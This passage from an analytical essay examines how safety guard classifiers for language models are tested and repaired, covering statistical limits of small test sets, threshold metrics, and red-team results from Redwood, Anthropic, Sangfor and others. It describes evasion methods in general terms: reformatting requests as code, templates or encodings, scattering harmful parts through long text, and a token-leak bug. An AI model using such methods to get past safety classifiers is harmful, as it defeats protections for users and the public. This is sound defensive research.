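The rule also applies to each part of a test set separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes using it for age and gender subgroups, and it applies to harm categories in the same way. A test with 3,000 harmful examples spread evenly over 100 categories has only 30 in each. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of HaloGuard 1.0's 2,416 subcategories, a team would need about 725,000 harmful test examples and no misses, but the guard's whole dataset has only 440,545 harmful records.

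Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the error rate can lead to bad decisions. A guard with no misses in 30 examples has an upper limit of 10%, so it might look worse than a guard with 15 misses in 300, although it could easily be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test result with what is already known, such as the guard's miss rate in similar categories. This makes better use of a small test, but it is risky for a new kind of harm, because results from familiar categories may be a poor guide.

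### When a test shows some errors

Most tests do find errors, and then the team needs a range. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. If the share of errors in n examples is q, the 95% range is

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a classifier misses 15 of 300 examples, its measured miss rate, q, is 5% and the range is 3.1% to 8.1%. The next table compares results with no errors to results with one error in ten.

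| Test examples | Upper limit with no errors | Range with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 7% to 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9% to 11% |

Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many examples. To measure a recall of 90% to within 3 percentage points, a team needs about 380 harmful examples, roughly as many as the Google Ads experiment used to train a classifier for its easier task.

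That experiment's test sets were small. On the harder task, the model trained on expert labels had a kappa of 0.38, measured on about 150 advertisements. If 40% of them were harmful and the model flagged about the same share, the 95% range is roughly 0.23 to 0.53, which extends down to the crowd-trained model's score of 0.23. On the easier task, with about 250 advertisements, the range is roughly 0.45 to 0.67, well above the crowd-trained model's 0.36. Testing both models on the same advertisements makes the difference between them more certain than these ranges suggest, but the gain on the harder task is still much less certain than the gain on the easier one.

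### What common test sets can establish

Artificial Analysis used 5,083 prompts from ToxicChat and all 450 from XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that contain alarming words. The table shows the highest error rate consistent with a perfect score on parts of these sets. It also includes the self-harm prompts in Llama Guard's evaluation data, whose number is estimated as a quarter of the 89 that Meta collected.

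| Part of the test set | Examples | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, self-harm prompts | about 22 | 13% missed |
| XSTest, safe prompts of one type | 25 on average | 11% wrongly flagged |
| XSTest, all unsafe prompts | 200 | 1.5% missed |
| XSTest, all safe prompts | 250 | 1.2% wrongly flagged |
| ToxicChat, toxic prompts | about 360 | 0.8% missed |
| ToxicChat, other prompts | about 4,700 | 0.06% wrongly flagged |

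Only ToxicChat has enough harmless prompts to check a false-positive rate of 0.1%. None of these sets can show that a classifier catches 99% of a particular kind of harm, unless that kind makes up most of ToxicChat's toxic prompts.

Larger benchmarks give more precise estimates for broad categories. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guards on 79,331 examples in eight categories, or almost 10,000 per category on average. Even 1,000 harmful examples in a category would be enough to estimate a recall of 84% to within about 2 points. Narrower harms, such as arson within the violence category, still need to be counted separately. *GuardSet-X* (2025) found that guards' performance varies widely across risk categories.

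### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

Testing for false alarms takes less labelling than testing for misses, because ordinary traffic contains plenty of harmless examples. For most of their weapons classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Few people in such a collection ask for help with a weapon, so the refusal rate is close to the false-positive rate and nobody has to label the conversations.

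The paper doesn't give the number of conversations used. With 1,000 conversations, a 0.1% refusal rate would mean one refusal, so the threshold would depend entirely on the highest-scoring conversation. The table shows how far the true refusal rate could be from the 0.1% target by chance alone.

| Conversations used | Refused at the chosen threshold | 95% range for the true refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
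| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

A team that wants to hit a refusal rate of 0.1% fairly precisely therefore needs tens of thousands of harmless examples. Even then, the threshold fits only the traffic it was set on. Two of Anthropic's systems with this setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic after deployment. Both rates were below the target, but the rate on a site for chemists could easily be above it. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

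When users break a policy more often, a team can't assume that its traffic is harmless, but it only has to label the messages that the classifier flags to estimate the false alarm rate. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 messages and annotators find that 900 of the flags are right. The other 100 are false alarms, about 0.1% of the harmless traffic.

Misses are much harder to count because they are hidden among the requests the classifier let through. If a million requests include 100 harmful ones and the classifier catches 90, annotators would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find each miss. Teams therefore measure recall mainly on harmful examples they have collected or generated, which may be easier or harder to catch than the harmful requests in real traffic.

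### Why F1 can mislead

F1 is usually the main metric reported for guard models. GuardBench, a leaderboard covering 40 safety datasets, reports F1, and Artificial Analysis puts average F1 first. But two guard models with nearly the same F1 can behave very differently at the thresholds companies use.

Na's LeanGuard and the smallest GuardReasoner model had nearly the same average F1 (82.90 and 82.05), but at a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful examples and the GuardReasoner model caught only 10.1%.

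The two guards differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in reasoning. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison at Apple in *Reasoning's Razor*. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's data and ran it on the same tests with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The figures are averages over nine test sets.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
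|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning improved accuracy, but at the default threshold the guard wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless examples. At a threshold strict enough for a busy service, reasoning reduced the guard's recall by about two thirds. Recall fell because reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict is wrong, so many harmless examples score as high as harmful ones and no threshold can separate them. In one example, a model gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards.

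Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 didn't solve the problem. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, averaged 15.5% recall when scored by the numbers it stated after reasoning, and 30.6% when scored by its token probabilities without reasoning. On several test sets, recall from the stated numbers was zero, partly because many examples received the same number.

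These results depend on a few harmless examples. The published percentages for the XSTest replies are consistent with 78 harmful replies and 368 harmless ones. With those counts, a 1% limit on the false alarm rate allows three false alarms, and a 0.1% limit allows none. The guard with reasoning had a recall of zero at the 1% limit, so at least four harmless replies must have scored at least as high as the highest-scoring harmful reply.

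Wrong test labels could make recall at a strict threshold look much worse than it is. If 2% of the examples labelled harmless are really harmful, a perfect classifier will give them high scores. To stay within a 1% false-positive rate, its threshold has to exclude about half of them, and if they score like the other harmful examples, it will exclude about half of those too. Label errors can't easily explain the gap between the two modes, though, because both were tested on the same labels.

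In another respect, the published recall figures are too favourable, because Chegini and colleagues fitted a separate threshold to each test set. A deployed guard usually has one threshold for all its traffic. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate with reasoning ranged from 6.7% on ToxicChat to 44.1% on the replies in HarmBench, so no single threshold would have suited both.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* argues instead that recall is the critical metric, because missed harm is worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a children's service with human reviewers. But a guard that flags everything has perfect recall, so recall means little without the false-positive rate.

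This weakens the evidence that a few thousand labels are enough for a guard model. Sreedhar and colleagues found that performance levelled off at 5,000 examples, but they measured F1, which doesn't show whether recall at a strict threshold was still rising. Cunningham and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they evaluated their probes at a 0.1% refusal rate. They found that training a probe on more than about a quarter of their data didn't improve it. However, they don't give the number of examples, and a quarter of Anthropic's synthetic data may still be a very large training set.

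### Using the same labels twice

Using the same small labelled set to choose a classifier and to report its accuracy tends to make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a guard that each miss 10% of harmful examples, and tests them all on the same 100 harmful examples. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will typically miss only about 5. The team would then report a miss rate of about 5% instead of 10%, and the version it chose would be no better than the rest. Versions of one guard tend to make similar errors, so the gap between the reported and true miss rates would usually be smaller.

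Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they combined pairs of classifiers, choosing the weight for each pair that let through the fewest attacks on the test set. The bias is probably small, because they tuned only one number per pair and found that equal weights worked almost as well for their best combination. The risk is greater in the Google Ads method, which repeats its training loop until agreement with the experts stops rising. If the same evaluation labels are used to decide when to stop and to calculate the final score, that score will tend to be too high.

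The usual remedy is to keep separate labels for training, for choosing the version and threshold, and for a final test that the team runs once. The sets should also come from different people where possible. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on attacks written by red-teamers, they used only attacks from people whose conversations were not in the training data, so a probe couldn't benefit from learning someone's style.

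For a rare harm, there may be too few examples to divide. A team with 100 could train on 50, use 25 to choose a version and test on 25, but catching all 25 would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 11%. With cross-validation, the team trains five times, each time holding out a different 20 examples, so that all 100 are used for testing. Catching all 100 would suggest a miss rate below about 3%, provided the team chose its method and threshold beforehand.

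## What red teams find that the training data left out

A separate test set can't reveal failures on kinds of examples that both it and the training set lack. If neither contains requests in Yoruba, or requests laid out as computer code, a classifier can score well and still miss all of them. Red teams look for such failures, and companies discover others in live traffic. Many have one of three causes: formats, topics and languages that the data didn't cover, surface features that happened to predict the labels, or too few harmless examples that look dangerous.

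### Unfamiliar formats and topics

A classifier that catches a request in plain English can miss the same request in another format. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave 100 harmful prompts to an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which caught 72% of them. They also rewrote each prompt in three formats that are rare in guard models' training data. Llama Guard caught 50% of the prompts when they were placed inside a template, 20% when they were made to look like computer code and 12% when they were encoded.

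The underlying requests were the same, so the change of format caused the drop. Missing data may not be the only reason, because a guard of that size may be unable to decode some encodings at all. In Wu and Wei's experiments, a probe on a seven-billion-parameter model didn't reach an error of 0.10 on disguised requests, even with a million labels.

Gaps in topic can be harder to notice because the text looks normal. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, runs in production. Sangfor had trained it on about 200,000 records. Between April and June 2026, the company found 15 kinds of content that the guard handled badly, and the paper gives results for six. Three of the six were familiar harms in an unfamiliar form, such as requests in classical Chinese, and the other three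 were new topics in ordinary language. On one of the new topics, help with gambling, the guard caught only 43% of harmful examples.

Guards with much larger training sets also did poorly on some of the same topics. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, Sangfor's guard had an F1 of 21.6. The eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, each trained on more than a million examples, scored 21.2 and 10.6. Their low scores may reflect policy more than failure, since their developers may never have meant them to block such claims. On gambling, these two guards scored 63.2 and 84.2 against 52.4 for Sangfor's, but they are also larger models.

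There is less evidence about long inputs. Sangfor's repair system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so its results don't cover failures that develop over a conversation. Languages with little training data are a clearer problem, since the only one of the 15 gaps that the system failed to close was an attack in such a language.

### Too few harmless examples

Unfamiliar formats can also make a guard flag too many harmless requests. Among role-play requests, Sangfor's guard caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was still 84 because about two thirds of the test examples were harmful.

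Ming and colleagues retrained the guard on harmful and harmless role play. The false-positive rate fell to 1.7%, while recall barely changed, at 97.7%. The original guard had evidently learnt to treat role play as a sign of harm, and the harmless examples corrected this.

For new topics, all the harmless examples were hard negatives. The harmless gambling examples, for instance, included advice that discourages gambling. If the harmless text had been unrelated to gambling, the guard could have separated the two classes by topic alone. After retraining, it caught 98.9% of harmful gambling examples and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, down from 17.8%.

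Sharma and colleagues saw a similar effect in preliminary experiments at Anthropic. When a classifier refused one kind of harmless request too often, they added that category to the harmless constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives. Some over-blocking remained in the finished chemical-weapons classifiers, which blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat, compared with an extra 0.38% of general traffic on Claude.ai.

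### Judges that favour an apology

A classifier that relies on a surface feature can agree closely with human labels as long as the feature and the label occur together. Suppose half the replies in a test set are safe, 80% of the safe ones contain an apology and none of the unsafe ones do. A classifier that labelled replies safe only if they contained an apology would agree with the human labels 90% of the time, but it would also label a harmful reply safe if it began with "I'm sorry".

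In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general models as safety judges. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse. Various models generated 2,303 pairs of replies, and three people judged which reply in each pair was safer.

In one test, each judge compared a reply with a copy that differed only in a feature unrelated to safety, such as an added apology or a made-up source. The right answer was always a tie. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the altered copy, minus the share in which it preferred the original. In a second test, the researchers altered every reply from one of two competing models and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table gives the results for an added apology.

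| Judge | Preference for the apology over an identical reply | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 12 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 12 points |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The first test exaggerates the practical problem, because a small cue can decide a comparison between two nearly identical replies. The second test is more realistic, and a 15-point shift is still enough to change which of two models looks safer. Swapping the order of the replies moved win rates by up to 29 points. Neither larger judges nor judges that agreed more with people were reliably more robust. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

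These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better. They were also general models following instructions, so the study can't show that the bias came from a particular set of safety labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute it to chatbots often apologising when they refuse harmful requests, which puts apologies and safety together in the text that models learn from. HaloGuard 2.0 gives more direct evidence that a classifier can learn a shortcut from its labels. Its first guard was trained on almost half a million labelled replies, but it learnt to judge the prompt instead of the reply.

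### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that tested whether repeated attacks and retraining could make a classifier almost perfectly reliable. In a task meant to be simple, a language model added one sentence to a short extract from a story, and the classifier had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury.

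Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets for training, of which 10% were injurious. The team fine-tuned a text encoder with 304 million parameters on these labels and then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those snippets. The team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people label them, which added 12,514 examples. Only 21% of these were still injurious.
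3. Contractors edited snippets with a tool that helped them find the classifier's weak points, which added 4,904 examples.

The team trained a new classifier after each round. It removed one ordinary snippet for each new example it added, which kept the training set at 166,210 examples. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the examples, not of adding more.

On 100,033 ordinary snippets, every version missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious ones. The thresholds were so strict that each version also flagged about a quarter of the harmless snippets. The three rounds had made no difference by this measure, but the average time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it.

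The ordinary test couldn't have shown this improvement. Two misses in 2,447 snippets are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.02% to 0.3%, and the snippets came from ordinary stories, not from people trying to fool the classifier. Someone trying to fool it could still find a failure in under an hour. The remaining failures seemed milder because the text implied injuries instead of describing them, though this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

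Redwood later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier still labelled more than 99% of held-out examples from the third round as harmless, although most were injurious. The model was probably too small to learn from them. It took a researcher about 40 minutes to find a blatant failure, in which a character's eyes explode. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' edits.

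The team drew two lessons about data collection. Contractors had looked for the lowest possible score, so they mostly produced borderline injuries, and the training data contained few of the severe failures that mattered most. The team had also updated the classifier only once during the final round, which let contractors repeat the same few tricks. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining would have forced them to find new ones.

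### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested its first constitutional classifiers on a much larger scale. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. The team estimates that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. They were offered up to $15,000 to find one method that would get a chatbot to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

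None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When full detail was required, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. One report had seemed to succeed, but this was because of a software error that better training data would not have fixed. The error released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

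The prototype's main fault was over-blocking. The improved version cut refusals from about 44% of traffic to 1.74%, and it also let through fewer of the participants' attacks in a random sample. But the participants had aimed those attacks at the prototype, and nobody in the programme tried to break the improved version, so the comparison may overstate how well it resists attack.

Cunningham and colleagues later found two weaknesses in a system of this type, which checked prompts and replies separately. The input classifier could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through a long, harmless text. The output classifier could miss a harmful reply that made sense only alongside the prompt. More labelled replies would not have solved this second problem, because the output classifier did not see the prompt.

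The team's main remedy was to switch to an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. The existing input classifier could do this without any special training, so the change needed no new labels. Later versions added a first stage to save computation, and the final version used a probe for that stage. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

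| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red teams found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in about 1,736 hours of attack. That is a good result, but the count is too small to rank the systems precisely. If the final system had been no better than the first, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, which is stronger evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. The rewards, the questions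 and the chatbots behind the classifiers also changed between tests.

The reward programme also missed some capable attackers. Expert red-teamers outside it found attacks on the two-stage system that worked across the questions, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Repairing a failure with a few examples

Once a team knows about a failure, it may need very few real examples to fix it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed a company had seen one successful example of each of six kinds of attack. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants of each kind, aimed at different harms. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless prompts, and set the threshold to keep refusals at their previous level.

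Fine-tuning on thousands of variants of six observed attacks cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three chatbots. It cut the success rate of altered versions of the attacks, which were absent from the fine-tuning data, by 93.6%. Writing more variants of each observed attack made a large difference, so the method depended on a model that could write them.

The altered versions were a mild test of adaptation, because the researchers chose them in advance, whereas real attackers would keep trying against the repaired guard. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but this may be partly because the guard was trained and tested on harmless prompts from the same source, WildChat.

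Sangfor's system applies a similar method in production. Staff confirm a failure and supply at least 30 examples, from which three language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples. An automatic check removes bad ones, leaving 50% to 70% of the batch. The system then retrains the guard from the base model on all the data it has kept so far. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

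The table shows F1 on six gaps, in the order Sangfor repaired them. The middle column gives the score just before each gap's repair, when the guard had already learnt from the repairs in the rows above.

| Gap | Original guard | Just before its own repair | After its own repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
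| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Repairing one gap helped only a little with others. Five earlier repairs aimed at other gaps, with at least 10,000 new examples in total, raised the score on mathematical notation by 11 points. The repair aimed at notation itself added another 28 points with 2,000 to 2,800 examples. For closing a known gap, the choice of examples therefore mattered far more than the number.

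The test examples came from Sangfor's own traffic, which could make the repairs look better than they are. To check this, Ming and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that matched the three unfamiliar formats. The final guard scored between 92 and 97 on these, so the repairs also worked on attacks from outside Sangfor's traffic.

Keeping only the new examples that the old guard got wrong or was unsure about lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points compared with the paper's usual mix, which also includes some easy examples. At least when repairing a guard, choosing only the hardest examples is a mistake, because the guard also needs training examples that it already classifies correctly.

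The one failed repair involved languages with little training data, where the models that write the examples are weak. The batch was poor, and the system handed the problem to staff after two attempts. A few labels are enough when a model can turn them into thousands of good examples, but otherwise people have to find or write those examples themselves.

### Damage from later training

Further training can also damage a guard model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They then counted how many of 20 harmful prompts each model refused.

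| Guard | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% |

The finding is a useful warning, but the figures are rough. Each of the 20 prompts is worth five percentage points, and the team identified refusals by keywords. That measure suits guard models badly because they are trained to output verdicts, not refusals. Llama Guard 3 scored only 5% before fine-tuning, and most of its outputs were neither clear refusals nor clear answers. After fine-tuning, all 20 of Granite Guardian's outputs were similarly unclear. It may have lost its learned tendency to give verdicts, its internal distinction between harmful and harmless text, or both. The team's measurements of its activations suggest that losing the internal distinction was at least part of the cause.

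A larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks showed a smaller effect, with the share of attacks that succeeded rising from 9.2% to 17.1%. Neither test shows what would happen if a team added 2,000 correctly labelled harmless prompts to a classifier's training data, because Alpaca teaches a model to answer instructions.

Hossain and colleagues reduced the damage with a penalty on changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. They calculated it from only 58 distinct prompts. Granite Guardian's refusals recovered to 75%, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below its starting point. But the attack success rate for physical harm rose from 0% to 10%, which the team attributes to limited coverage of that category in the 58 prompts. Sangfor avoids the problem by starting again from the base model and keeping the old data. Over six repairs, its guard's scores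 rose on five of six general benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

### When attackers adapt

People who favour quick repair often argue that no fixed dataset can be complete, because attackers look for whatever it lacks. The record supports this argument, since Sangfor's guard needed 15 repairs in about two months and experts broke a version of Anthropic's system after years of work on such defences.

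Some teams therefore try to automate the search for gaps. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that searches for newly published attack datasets every week or month, selects some partly by popularity, and adds them to its knowledge base. This means it can't cover an attack that nobody has published. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts that differ from its training data and updates itself on those. This worked well for prompts in strange formats. When Ming and colleagues tested it on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, its F1 was only 18.8, because the text looked ordinary and never triggered an update.

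Repairing a classifier after an attack also comes too late if one success is enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues accept that the value of a rapid response depends on how quickly a company notices an attack and on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs many detailed answers may lose access before getting them all, but one who needs only a single answer will already have it.

Broad coverage at the start still helps, because it makes the remaining attacks harder to find and sometimes less useful. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks that evaded their older classifiers also reduced the chatbot's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive worse help, although a better attack might avoid this loss of accuracy. The fact that attackers adapt is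 a reason to set aside resources for repairs, but it doesn't justify starting with a small dataset.

### Whether more data would have prevented the failures

For some gaps in the training data, researchers have changed the data and seen the failure appear or go away, which shows that the gap caused it. For other gaps, they infer the link from what the data probably lacked.

| Missing from the data | Failure | Basis for the link |
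|---|---|---|
| A harmful topic | Missed harm | Experiment: Islam and Surdeanu removed topics, and Ming and colleagues added them |
| Harmless examples in a new format | Over-blocking | Experiment: Ming and colleagues added them |
| Replies that don't match their prompt | The guard ignores the reply | Experiment: the HaloGuard 2.0 team added them |
| Harmful replies that contain an apology | The judge prefers apologies | Inference |
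| Long inputs | Missed harm | Inference |
| Examples in a rare language | Missed harm or over-blocking | Mostly inference |

All the experiments in the table changed which examples the training set contained. There is much less evidence about the effect of the total number of examples. The most direct is Sharma and colleagues' finding that more training data made their classifiers more robust, even against attacks that used disguises absent from training. But they used a fixed collection of attacks. A red team that could study each classifier might have found the one trained on more data just as easy to break, by different means.

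I know of no published study that trains the same classifier on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and has a new red team spend equal time attacking each version. Cost is one likely reason. Anthropic's first system in the table above had 18.7 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries. A study would need about 2.4 million queries against each classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. The comparison would be affordable on an easier task like Redwood's, where contractors found a failure every 13 to 44 minutes.
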